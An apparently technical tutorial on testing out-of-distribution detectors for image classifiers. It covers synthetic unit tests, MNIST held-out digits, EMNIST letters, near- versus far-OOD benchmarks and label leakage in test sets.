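Detectors that seem to handle one kind of outlier well can also differ greatly on outliers of that kind. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studied detectors that almost perfectly separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers. For each house-number photograph, an algorithm searched for the altered version that a detector would rate as most normal.

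In one experiment, the algorithm could change an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In another, it could rotate, move, scale or skew the image. In a third, it searched through new house numbers from an image generator. The results below are AUROCs for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Original images | Colours changed | Position and shape changed | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
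| CSI | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 95.3% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 48.4% | 74.7% | 16.9% |
| CEDA | 98.7% | 91.2% | 63.6% | 43.5% |

The differences between detectors are more informative than the drop in scores, which is expected when an algorithm searches for the worst case. On the original images, all four detectors scored within about one percentage point of each other, but after the colour changes, the gap between the best and worst was more than 50 points. The Mahalanobis detector did no better than guessing, although the images still showed house numbers.

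Noise sets vary even less than photographs of house numbers, so a score of 100% applies only to a narrow range of possible noise. Lower contrast, a darker background or some blur could change the result.

### Why failures on simple images matter

Simple synthetic images are still worth testing because similar ones occur in practice. A camera can return a black frame when something covers the lens, a scanner can produce stripes, and a faulty sensor can produce static. A digit classifier that labels such an image a 3 with high confidence has a defect, even if it handles letters from other alphabets well.

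Ahmed and Courville doubt that the standard tests are good benchmarks, but accept that the tests might serve as a preliminary check of reliability or help diagnose odd failures, such as those of density models.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, turned the idea into a procedure for classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. They propose 17 simple tests, which they call "OOD unit-tests", after the small automatic tests that programmers run on individual parts of a program. The tests fall into four groups:

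- **Independent pixels:** uniform noise, Gaussian noise, noise whose colour channels are each fully on or off, and photographs with shuffled pixels
- **Flat images:** black, white, a random grey, and a random colour
- **Stripes:** two kinds of three-coloured images, and horizontal or vertical stripes in random colours
- **Blurred images:** three kinds of smoothed noise, blurred versions of the shuffled photographs, and soft blobs

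Some recipes cover a wider range of noise than the older noise sets. For Gaussian noise, the program picks a new standard deviation for each image from seven values between 0.05 and 0.5, so the test includes both faint, grey static and harsh static. The program then clips the pixels to the valid range to keep every image physically possible.

Each test has 400 images. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 exceeds 10%, that is, if it accepts more than 40 of the 400. Users can change the suggested 10% limit. The final result is the number of failed tests, which should be 0 for a strong detector.

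Bitterwolf and colleagues keep these results out of the average benchmark score because an average can hide a serious failure. Their benchmark of photographs, NINCO, has 64 classes. If a detector had a mean FPR95 of 30% on these classes and also accepted every black image, adding black images as a 65th class would raise the mean only to 31.1%.

Averaging can also make a detector look better than it is. If its mean FPR95 is 50% on the 64 classes and it accepts no images in the 17 simple tests, the combined mean is 39.5%. Including the simple tests lowers the mean by more than ten points, although the detector is no better at recognising unfamiliar objects.

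### Good detectors that accept black frames

Many detectors, including some that did well on photographs, failed these supposedly easy tests. ViM, which combines a network's features and logits, failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 models. So did the Mahalanobis distance and a variant of it.

The examples below use a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Pretrained models were first trained on a larger collection of photographs. The figures are FPR95 scores.

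| Model and detector | Black | White | Grey | One random colour | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, pretrained, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, not pretrained, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| ConvNeXt, not pretrained, maximum softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% |

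Tests that look redundant gave different results. The pretrained ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis detector rejected nearly all images of a single random colour but accepted every image that was solid black, white or grey. A tester who tried only random colours would have missed this failure, even though solid black, white or grey images are what a faulty camera is most likely to produce.

The figures for the black set and the white set are all either 0% or 100%, because the 400 images in each set differ only in size and file format. Each set is effectively one test case repeated 400 times. The number of images matters more for random noise and stripes. If a detector's true error rate on such images were 10%, the rate measured on 400 of them would have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

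Under the 10% rule, several MNIST detectors would also fail on uniform noise, including the logit-based Mahalanobis detector of Abdelzad and colleagues and the ordinary network of Kristiadi and colleagues. Variational Bayes would fail despite an AUROC above 90%, because the rule depends on how the detector performs at a usable threshold.

A set of checks adapted for MNIST would need only greyscale images. An all-black image is particularly important because it represents an empty box on a form. An autoencoder may reconstruct it almost perfectly and so rate it as normal. Shafaei and colleagues therefore rejected inputs with either unusually low or unusually high reconstruction error. The brightness rule described above would also accept a black image, because it rejects only images that are too bright.

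Even passing the whole set would not prove that a detector recognises digits. A detector could exclude empty boxes with a lower limit on brightness, and static with a limit on the difference between neighbouring pixels. With a few more rules like these for stripes and blurred noise, it could pass every test and still accept a letter K.

### How much each result should count

Failing a noise test is stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose half of all detectors are sound, meaning that they reliably reject inputs that are not digits. Suppose also that 99% of the sound detectors pass the test, but so do 80% of the others, because noise is easy to reject for many reasons. A pass then raises the probability that a detector is sound from 50% to about 55%, while a failure lowers it to about 5%.

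| Result | Sound detectors, out of 100 | Unsound detectors, out of 100 | Chance that a detector with this result is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 49.5 | 40 | 55% |
| Fail | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |

If 99% of sound detectors and 80% of unsound ones pass a test, a pass raises the chance that a detector is sound from 50% to only 55%, whereas a failure lowers it to 5%. These percentages are invented, but a failure is more informative than a pass whenever nearly all sound detectors pass and most unsound ones do too. A harder test would make a pass more informative by reducing the share of unsound detectors that pass.

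Testing on more noise images would not add much evidence, and testing on a second kind of noise adds less than it seems to if the same simple property distinguishes both kinds from digits.

Some failures matter more than others. A form reader will never receive unclipped N(0, 1) noise unless another part of the software malfunctions, and a program can check for negative pixels before it runs the classifier. Failing on adversarial noise matters if someone might attack the system, but it does not mean that ordinary static will cause errors. Failing on black images matters even in ordinary use, because empty boxes are common on forms.

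A detector that fails a check can still be useful. The pretrained ConvNeXt and Mahalanobis combination accepted every black image, yet it rejected about half of the unfamiliar objects in NINCO. A developer could keep it and add a separate rule that rejects blank images. This would make the system safer, but a later pass on black images would be due to the added rule and would not show that the detector's own score had improved.

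## Building closer tests from digits and letters

MNIST can supply OOD inputs that match the training digits in strokes, size and centring. A tester can leave one digit out of training and use it as the unfamiliar class, written by the same people and prepared by the same program as the other nine. Handwritten letters from the same archive are nearly as close to the training digits, and can test a classifier trained on all ten.

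### Holding out one digit at a time

Ahmed and Courville recommend training as many classifiers as there are classes, each with a different class missing. For MNIST, the procedure is:

1. Pick a digit, say 4, and delete every 4 from the training images, including any kept aside for choosing settings.
2. Train a new classifier with nine outputs on the remaining digits.
3. Compute whatever else the detector needs, such as class means or stored training features, from those nine digits alone.
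4. Score the MNIST test images, with about 9,000 images of familiar digits as the in-distribution group and about 1,000 4s as the OOD group.
5. Repeat for the other nine digits and report all ten results.

A form reader needs a network trained on all ten digits, which leaves no unseen digit for testing. The test therefore uses these ten nine-digit networks to evaluate the training method and detector together. Its results apply to the finished classifier only to the extent that nine-digit and ten-digit networks behave alike.

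Ahmed and Courville advise against relying on a single split, since one fixed choice of unseen classes may happen to suit a particular method. In their CIFAR-10 results, the average precision of the maximum softmax probability ranged from 14.1% when cars were held out to 49.1% when deer were, compared with 10% for guessing. Repeated runs with the same held-out class differed much less, with standard deviations of at most 1.3 points. The network probably labelled many cars as trucks with high confidence, since trucks were still in the training data. A tester who held out only cars would have concluded that the detector barely beats guessing.

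The difficulty of the test also depends on which digit is left out. *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes a version without class labels, in which detectors train on 80% of the images of nine digits and are tested on the other 20% plus every image of the tenth. *Fence GAN* (2019) uses the same set-up and reports that competing methods did badly when the missing digit was 1, 7 or 9. A 7 or a 9 resembles digits that stay in training. A 1 is a single stroke, and density models and autoencoders tend to rate simple images as normal.

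Both papers use AUPR, and their figures are hard to compare with results on the ordinary test set because the score from guessing differs. Guessing gives about 10% on the ordinary test set but 36% in the 80/20 set-up, where about 7,000 anomalies join 12,600 familiar digits. The score from guessing also varies with the size of the anomalous class, from 33% for 5, the rarest digit, to 39% for 1, the most common.

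A held-out digit can still differ from the others in a trivial way. The average brightness of a 1 is about 0.08 and that of a 0 is about 0.17, because the strokes of a 1 cover fewer pixels. A detector that rejected dark images would catch many held-out 1s without recognising their shape. Scoring each held-out digit by brightness alone takes a few seconds and shows which digits have this problem.

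The opposite problem occurs when the missing class overlaps with the others. *Testing the Test* (2026) points out that the procedure assumes the missing class is well separated from the rest in whatever features the detector uses. When they overlap, many images from the missing class look more normal than the rarer images from the familiar classes. The comparison then depends heavily on which class is missing, and some missing classes can even be scored as more normal than the familiar ones. The paper proposes measuring the overlap beforehand, without training anything.

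### Larger splits

Other tests leave out several digits at once. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) trained on the digits 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 as the OOD inputs. Work on open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes while flagging unknown ones, usually trains on six digits and tests on the other four. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) averaged results over five random splits of this kind, and later papers kept the format.

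Neal and colleagues describe the difficulty of a split by its "openness":

openness = 1 − √(K/M)

where K is the number of classes in training and M the number in the test.

| Split | Possible choices | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits against one | 10 | 5.1% |
| Six against four | 210 | 22.5% |
| Five against five | 252 | 29.3% |

Openness does not account for which classes are missing, even though this can matter more than how many are missing. In tests on ImageNet photographs, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021, *Open-Set Recognition*) found that choosing unknown classes more similar to the known ones lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

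The difficulty of a digit split depends mainly on whether similar digits fall on opposite sides. The split at 5 puts 4 against 9, 1 against 7, and 3 against both 5 and 8, so it is probably harder than most. In a random split with six known digits and four unknown, 4 and 9 fall on opposite sides 53% of the time. They are both known in 33% of splits and both unknown in 13%, and in those cases the detector doesn't have to separate them. With five random splits, there is also an 8% chance that a given digit is never held out.

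Holding out each digit in turn tests every similar pair in both directions. Training on nine digits also makes the network learn more about shapes than training on five would, so it is closer to the ten-digit network. Holding out several digits at once takes less compute, but the pooled result can hide a weakness on one of them. If three unknown digits have an AUROC of 99% and the fourth has 90%, the average over equal numbers of images is still 96.75%.

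### Scores on held-out digits

The following AUROCs are averages over five six-against-four splits of MNIST, as Vaze and colleagues report them.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, 2018 baseline | 97.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 98.8% |
| Maximum softmax probability, improved training | 98.6% |
| Maximum logit, improved training | 99.3% |
| ARPL+CS | 99.7% |

Neal and colleagues generate counterfactual images. An encoder network turns a real digit into a short list of numbers. An optimisation algorithm adjusts these numbers to lower the classifier's confidence in every known digit, and a generator network turns the result back into an image. The new images look like handwriting but belong to no known class, and Neal and colleagues use 6,400 of them as an extra "unknown" class in training. ARPL+CS also trains on generated images and learns points in feature space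 that represent what each class is not.

Vaze and colleagues got most of that improvement with an ordinary classifier. Better training, including more augmentation and label smoothing, raised the baseline by 0.8 points. Scoring images by the top logit instead of the top probability added another 0.7. Unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features and so smaller logits, and softmax removes much of the information about logit size.

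Good methods have little room to improve their AUROC on these tests, since the best is already within 0.3 points of a perfect score. The improved training that helped the baseline made ARPL+CS slightly worse on MNIST, from 99.7% to 99.2%, although it helped on all the photograph datasets. Neal and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.6 points across splits for the softmax baseline, so a gap of a few tenths between two papers means little unless both used the same splits.

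Some detectors still have trouble with held-out digits. In OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues tested 13 detectors that work on an already trained classifier, and the AUROCs ranged from 66.3% to 98.1%. They ran each method only once, with LeNet, a small network, but a range of more than 30 points is unlikely to come from random variation between runs.

The detectors also differ more in FPR95 than in AUROC. In the 0-to-4 test, Vernekar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.2% for the maximum softmax probability, which accepted 18.2% of the unfamiliar digits at the FPR95 threshold. Across seven detectors, AUROC ranged only from 92.3% to 94.8%, while FPR95 ranged from 15.3% for mutual information to 50.0% for the Mahalanobis distance.

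### Letters from the same archive

EMNIST (Extended MNIST) adds handwritten letters. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) built it from NIST Special Database 19, which contains 814,255 characters by more than 500 writers, including the digits used to make MNIST. EMNIST's letters therefore come from the same forms and scanners as MNIST's digits.

The conversion is similar to MNIST's but not identical. Instead of keeping to MNIST's box of 20 by 20 pixels, Cohen and colleagues wanted to use as much of the frame as possible:

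1. Blur the original black-and-white scan of 128 by 128 pixels slightly.
2. Cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the character.
3. Centre it in a square as long as its longer side.
4. Add an empty border of two pixels.
5. Shrink the result to 28 by 28.

The longer side of an EMNIST character usually spans at least 24 pixels, compared with 20 in MNIST. Enlarging a character from 20 to 24 pixels increases its area by 44%, so EMNIST letters have more ink and reach into a margin that is almost always black in MNIST. Simple networks classified EMNIST digits more accurately than MNIST digits at every network size, and Cohen and colleagues think this is probably because EMNIST digits fill more of the frame.

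EMNIST therefore adds a small covariate shift to the semantic shift. Its digits can serve as a control because they went through the same conversion as its letters. If a detector rejects 5% of MNIST digits but 30% of EMNIST digits, the conversion accounts for much of its success on letters. Measuring the AUROC between EMNIST digits and EMNIST letters is a cleaner test, because both groups fill the frame equally. Both datasets come from the same archive, so the network may have seen the MNIST versions of some control digits in training.

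Common copies of EMNIST store each image with its rows and columns swapped. A tester who doesn't swap them back will test the detector on letters that are mirrored and lying on their side.

### Which letters to leave out

Some letters cannot count as OOD because nobody could tell them from a digit. Cohen and colleagues name lowercase l, lowercase i and the digit 1 as a major source of errors when a classifier must recognise both letters and digits. The conversion makes this worse by scaling all characters to similar sizes, which removes a clue readers would use.

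O and 0 are another obvious pair. Z can look like 2, S like 5, lowercase b like 6, capital B like 8, and lowercase g and q like 9. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) found I, L, G and Q the hardest to separate from the other letters. This doesn't measure how often letters are confused with digits, so results from letter classifiers alone are not enough to decide which letters to exclude.

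The EMNIST Letters set combines the capital and lowercase forms of each letter, so a tester who drops lowercase l also loses capital L, which resembles no digit. The 62-class version separates the two forms, but people do not always write them differently. A reasonable choice is to drop B, G, I, L, O, Q, S and Z entirely and keep the other 18 letters. The tester can also report a separate score on all 26.

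Look-alikes limit the AUROC here as they do on Omniglot. If a share q of the OOD images scores like average digits and the detector separates all the others perfectly, then

AUROC = 1 − q/2

With 26 equally common letters, this gives:

| Letters that look exactly like digits | Share of images | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| O | 3.8% | 98.1% |
| I, L, O | 11.5% | 94.2% |
| I, L, O, S, Z | 19.2% | 90.4% |
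| B, G, I, L, O, Q, S, Z | 30.8% | 84.6% |

The lower rows are exaggerated, since most people's S does not look exactly like a 5, but they show that a low score on all 26 letters can come from the test instead of the detector.

Vernekar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.6% and an FPR95 of 28.0% for the maximum softmax probability on EMNIST letters, and they do not mention excluding any letters. The FPR95 shows that the detector fails on more than I, L and O, which the AUROC alone could not show. Those three letters make up only 11.5% of the images, so even if the detector accepted all of them, it must also have accepted at least 18% of the images of the other 23 letters.

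A score can also be too good. A detector can exceed the limits in the table by ranking all 0s below the other digits, but it then rejects some real 0s. At a threshold that accepts 95% of digits, it can reject at most about half of the 0s. If Os had exactly the same shapes as 0s, it would also accept about half of the Os, or 1.9% of all letters. Vernekar and colleagues report a lower FPR95 of 1.6% for their own detector, so either handwritten Os differ visibly from 0s or the detector used something besides shape.

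Their classifier has an extra OOD class, which they trained on two kinds of generated image. Some are real digits changed in directions in which digits hardly vary, which they note mostly alters the background. Others are decoded from improbable codes, which alters the strokes. A network that has learned to classify images with altered backgrounds as OOD may do the same with EMNIST letters simply because they extend into MNIST's empty margin.

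Their results for networks trained on 0 to 4 fit this explanation. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the FPR95 in brackets.

| OOD set | Maximum softmax probability | Trained with generated outliers |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST letters | 92.8% (25.3%) | 99.1% (3.7%) |
| MNIST digits 5 to 9 | 94.2% (18.2%) | 93.8% (23.0%) |

The generated outliers greatly improved detection of letters but made detection of held-out digits slightly worse. The held-out digits have the same margin as the training digits, so a detector can't use the background to tell them apart. Testing on EMNIST's own digits would show whether the margin causes the difference between these results.

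### Other character sets

Several other datasets use MNIST's format of 28 by 28 grey pixels and ten classes:

- KMNIST contains cursive Japanese characters from old books. The strokes are handwritten, but the tools, paper and scanning differ from MNIST's.
- Kannada-MNIST contains handwritten digits in the script of the Kannada language of southern India. They are digits in meaning, so a tester has to decide whether "not a digit" refers to the meaning or to the ten shapes the classifier knows. The Kannada zero is a circle. If it scored like an average digit, it alone would limit the AUROC to 95%.
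- notMNIST's typeface letters differ from MNIST in both class and style.
- FashionMNIST's clothes are mostly filled areas instead of strokes.
- QMNIST contains further digits from the NIST archive, prepared to match MNIST. It is useful as a control, since a detector should accept them.

*Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) used QMNIST in this way. Its detector could distinguish KMNIST from MNIST but not QMNIST from MNIST, and both results are correct.

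For the maximum softmax probability, two studies allow a comparison across several sets. The FPR95 is in brackets.

| OOD set | 2016 network | 2019 network |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST letters | – | 93.6% (28.0%) |
| notMNIST | 85% | 97.4% (13.1%) |
| FashionMNIST | – | 99.5% (1.6%) |
| Omniglot | 96% | 100% (0.0%) |
| Gaussian noise | 90% | 100% (0.0%) |

The first column comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel and the second from Vernekar and colleagues. The AUROC on notMNIST rose by 12 points between the two studies, so a set's difficulty depends heavily on the network. The 2019 network detected Omniglot as easily as noise. Vernekar and colleagues mention shrinking the Omniglot drawings but not inverting them, so the background may have stayed white, which could explain a perfect score.

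Omniglot is sometimes a harder test. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) describes a test on a mixture of 24% MNIST digits and 76% Omniglot characters, in which a convolutional network's confidence was a poor guide to whether its prediction was right.

### What counts as near

Yang and colleagues classify notMNIST and FashionMNIST as near-OOD for MNIST because they share a similar background style, so even a white boot on a black background counts as near-OOD. Their far-OOD sets are textures and photographs of objects and scenes.

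Vernekar and colleagues instead call EMNIST letters a challenging set for MNIST because both are handwritten, and they describe notMNIST as containing synthetic characters. Omniglot is also handwritten, but they do not call it challenging, and their softmax detector rejected all of it.

If near-OOD means that inputs differ mainly in class, held-out digits fit the definition best, followed by EMNIST letters. Images of clothes fit it badly because they have broad grey areas, while digits have thin strokes. Yet several detectors had lower AUROCs on the sets that Yang and colleagues call near than on held-out digits.

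| Detector | Held-out digits | notMNIST and FashionMNIST | Textures and photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 96.2% | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| ODIN | 98.0% | 92.4% | 99.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.5% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.8% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Gram matrices | 82.3% | 73.9% | 99.8% |

The Gram-matrix detector, which compares correlations between channels inside the network, was the best of the 13 on textures and photographs and the worst on notMNIST and FashionMNIST. For the Mahalanobis detector, held-out digits were clearly the hardest set. The held-out test uses networks trained on six digits and the other tests use networks trained on ten, so small gaps between columns mean little.

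Detection difficulty can't settle how near a dataset is to MNIST either, because it changes with the detector. Vernekar and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector scored 93.2% on EMNIST letters, 50.9% on Gaussian noise and 19.8% on Omniglot. By those scores, noise would be nearer to MNIST than letters are. A result is therefore easier to interpret when the tester names the dataset and describes how it differs from MNIST, rather than reporting only a "near-OOD" average.

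### When the unseen class was in training

A held-out-class test is invalid if the class was not actually held out. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports this mistake in a test of a detector on scanned documents. The detector randomly switches off parts of a network, records how the internal representation of a document changes, and measures how unusual the pattern of changes is. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 32.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

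The network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of normal documents also contained them, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. The test counted this as an error. Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detector. The AUROC rose to 91.1%, averaged over five seeds. Three other document classes scored between 81.8% and 89.1% when held out properly.

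The same thing could happen with digits if a tester took a classifier already trained on all ten digits and relabelled the 1s as OOD. The 1s would cluster tightly around their own class mean. If an average 1 scored as more normal than 70% of the other digits, the AUROC would be 30%. For a digit that people write in more varied ways, the AUROC might be near 50%, which is easier to mistake for the result of a weak detector.

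Balachandran proposes a check that needs no retraining. It fits a simple linear classifier, using the labels, to separate the supposed OOD class from the rest. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly while every ordinary detector has an AUROC below 65%, the class has probably leaked into training. On photographs, the check flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean tests. A measure of how much the classes overlap in feature space, similar in purpose to the one in *Testing the Test*, did not separate leaks from clean tests, because a leaked class can form a separate group.

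Balachandran also applied the check to 24 standard pairings of different datasets. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a pair that is hard but has no such leak. Tests on noise, Omniglot or EMNIST letters are thus unlikely to have this leak, which is mainly a risk when someone divides a single dataset. The check may be less useful for MNIST, since a linear classifier can probably separate most digits very well even when they were properly held out. Counting the labels in the training set and in the detector's reference set is simpler and more certain.

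### A test plan for one digit classifier

Suppose a developer has a convolutional network that classifies the ten digits and wants to compare the maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and nearest-neighbour detectors.

These tests use a ten-digit network trained with five seeds and, for each digit, a nine-digit network trained without it, also with five seeds. All 55 networks share the same architecture and settings, and training them takes little compute because MNIST networks are small. One seed would not be enough, because Abdelzad and colleagues found that the seed alone can change FPR95 considerably.

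**Thresholds and settings.** Each detector's threshold should accept 95% of 5,000 digits held out from the training set. For the nine-digit networks, the held-out digits should also exclude the missing digit. Any other settings, such as the number of neighbours, should be chosen on FashionMNIST alone, and FashionMNIST should then be left out of the results.

**OOD sets.** Test the nine-digit networks on their missing digit and the ten-digit networks on everything else.

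| OOD set | Leave out | Images | Main difference from MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each MNIST digit in turn | Nothing | About 1,000 per digit | Class only |
| EMNIST letters | B, G, I, L, O, Q, S, Z | 7,200 (400 per letter) | Class, fuller frame |
| Kannada digits | Zero | 9,000 | Script, writers, scanning |
| KMNIST | Look-alikes found by inspection | Up to 10,000 | Script, brush strokes, scanning |
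| Omniglot, inverted | Alphabets with digit-like characters | About 9,200 | Script, thinner strokes |
| notMNIST | I | 9,000 | Letters, printed typefaces |

One control is to run the ten-digit networks on EMNIST digits and QMNIST digits and report the share that each detector rejects, which should be close to 5%. Another is to score every OOD set by mean brightness, to see how well a single number can do. Black images, noise and stripes belong in a separate list of pass/fail checks.

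The results table should give each detector's AUROC and FPR95 on each OOD set, as a mean and standard deviation over the five seeds. It should list all ten held-out digits, followed by their average and the worst one, and do the same for the 18 letters, with the score on all 26 in a footnote. With 400 images per letter, an FPR95 of 20% has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so small differences between letters are not worth interpreting. The table should also include the classifier's accuracy on familiar digits, because a change that improves detection may reduce that accuracy.

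It also helps to record which digit the network assigns to each input it wrongly accepts. If the network labels most of the accepted 4s in the held-out test as 9s, the detector has trouble with one pair of shapes. If the labels are spread over many digits, the problem is more general. The developer should publish these counts with the code that prepares the images and the list of excluded characters, so that another tester can rebuild the same sets.

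## Whether closer tests tell us more

The argument for closer tests has three steps:

1. When a classifier in use makes a mistake on an unfamiliar input, the input is usually plausible, such as a letter in a box meant for a digit.
2. Good detectors already score close to the maximum on far-away inputs, so these inputs no longer show which detector is better.
3. Close inputs do show this, so testers should prefer them.

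Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that tests on far-OOD inputs miss the complexity of real situations. They surveyed 63 articles from 2015 to 2021 and found MNIST in 56% of them and Gaussian noise in 22%. Most of the evidence for and against their view comes from tests on photographs, especially with classifiers trained on ImageNet.

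### How near-OOD became the hard case

In 2020, Winkens and colleagues proposed the confusion log probability (CLP) as a measure of how hard an OOD set is. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) explains and applies it. An ensemble of classifiers gives each OOD image x an average probability cₖ(x) of belonging to the in-distribution class k, and

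CLPₖ = log(mean of cₖ(x) over the OOD images)

A higher value means more confusion and a harder task. For MNIST against FashionMNIST, the values lie between −7.26 and −7.15, so the ensemble gives pictures of clothes an average probability below 0.08% for any one digit. The ten digits together get less than 1%, so the ensemble must also have learned classes for the clothes. A digit detector has not been trained on those classes, so a pair that is easy by this measure can still be hard for it.

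The paper treats values beyond −6.5 as far-OOD, which puts FashionMNIST far from MNIST. OpenOOD calls the same pair near.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called near-OOD detection a major challenge. Their main example was CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, for which the best published AUROC was 85%. They raised it to 96% with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. With one example image of each unknown class, they reached 98.7%.

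The test images stayed the same, so how hard the test was depended partly on the network. ImageNet-21K contains cats, trucks and most of the other CIFAR-10 classes, so the transformers had probably already learned features that distinguish the "unknown" classes.

### Which mistakes occur in use

Whether most mistakes involve plausible unknown classes depends on the application. As an invented example, suppose a form reader processes 100,000 boxes, one in 1,000 of which contains a letter, and misreads 0.5% of the digits. It would process 100 letters and misread about 500 digits, so a test on letters would cover only a sixth of the potential errors.

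In their ImageNet-OOD study, Yang and colleagues separate two goals that researchers often treat as one. In new-class detection, the detector should reject images of unknown classes and accept all others. In failure detection, it should reject every image the classifier gets wrong, including images of known classes.

The better detector can depend on the goal. Averaged over 13 networks, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than the maximum softmax probability at new-class detection (80.5% against 79.8%) but a lower one at failure detection (84.1% against 86.9%). Its gain at new-class detection came from ranking misclassified ImageNet images higher, not from ranking the new classes lower. A form reader meant to keep wrong digits out of a database should do the opposite and rank misclassified images lower.

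Some images of unknown classes are also harmless. Recalcati and colleagues describe a scene classifier that labels a photograph from the ImageNet class "alp" as "mountain". The class name is new to the classifier, but most users would accept the answer.

Faulty equipment and empty boxes produce far-away inputs, so the first step of the argument fails for systems that often receive them. The argument is most convincing for a form reader whose software already removes blank and damaged images and whose users sometimes write letters in the wrong box. Even then, evaluators should both test the form reader on letters and check for misread digits.

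### Whether far-away sets are saturated

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, which they revised in November 2026, compared ten detectors on one ImageNet classifier. Their OOD sets include two that researchers usually call far and two that they call near:

- iNaturalist: photographs of plants
- Textures: images of 47 kinds of pattern, such as stripes
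- NINCO: 64 classes, mostly of animals, plants and food
- SSB-hard: 1,000 classes that are close to ImageNet's classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy

The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors. SCALE, which rescales the network's activations before computing the logits, was the best of the ten on all four sets. The last column is for a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples of both groups.

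| OOD set | Maximum softmax | Nearest neighbours | SCALE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 88.3% | 83.8% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Textures | 82.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| NINCO | 80.2% | 80.0% | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| SSB-hard | 72.1% | 63.8% | 77.2% | 96.8% |

The best scores on iNaturalist and Textures leave little room for improvement, as expected from the second step of the argument. Long and colleagues still consider these sets useful as basic checks, but less useful for comparing strong detectors.

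The gap between the best and worst of the ten detectors was nevertheless larger on the far sets (15 points on Textures and 14 on iNaturalist) than on the near ones (13 on SSB-hard and 12 on NINCO). On SSB-hard, seven of the ten scored within 2.3 points of each other. Saturation mainly affects comparisons among the best detectors. The top three were within 1.5 points of each other on Textures but spanned 4.4 points on SSB-hard.

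The nearest-neighbour detector beat the softmax score by 13.5 points on Textures and lost to it by 8.3 on SSB-hard, so a tester who used only Textures would choose the worse of the two for SSB-hard. The nearest-neighbour detector also lost on iNaturalist, a far set, so distance alone does not explain the reversal. A tester who wanted only the best of the ten detectors would have chosen SCALE with any of these sets.

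### What a close set can reveal

ImageNet-OOD is a stronger example of a close set that changed a conclusion. Yang and colleagues took 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, which shares its sources and collection method with ImageNet, and removed ambiguous classes by hand. They compared results on ImageNet-OOD with results on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another source.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
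|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH-B, a detector that simplifies the network's activations, beat the plain softmax score by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD, this lead disappeared, and none of the nine detectors tested beat the softmax score by even one point. Much of the apparent progress on OpenImage-O may therefore have come from the detectors' sensitivity to how the images looked.

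A separate comparison supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues grouped images by their distance from ImageNet, measured in another network's features. At the same distance, newer detectors were better at flagging familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, such as paintings, than at flagging new objects.

The closer test was more informative in this case because the leading detectors' scores differed less on it than on the other set. This suggested that their differences on the other set had little to do with recognising new classes.

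### Wrong labels in close sets

Close test sets are harder to build correctly because they can accidentally include classes from the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets for ImageNet. Excluding unclear cases, they found that 41.6% of the SSB-hard images showed an object from an ImageNet class. For example, SSB-hard has a class for rainbow lorikeets, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class.

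Far sets can have the same fault. The share was 25.6% for Textures, where a striped image may show a zebra, but 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants.

Such errors can penalise the better classifier. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised oranges in the background. The test counted this as a mistake, although "orange" is an ImageNet class. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a correct rejection.

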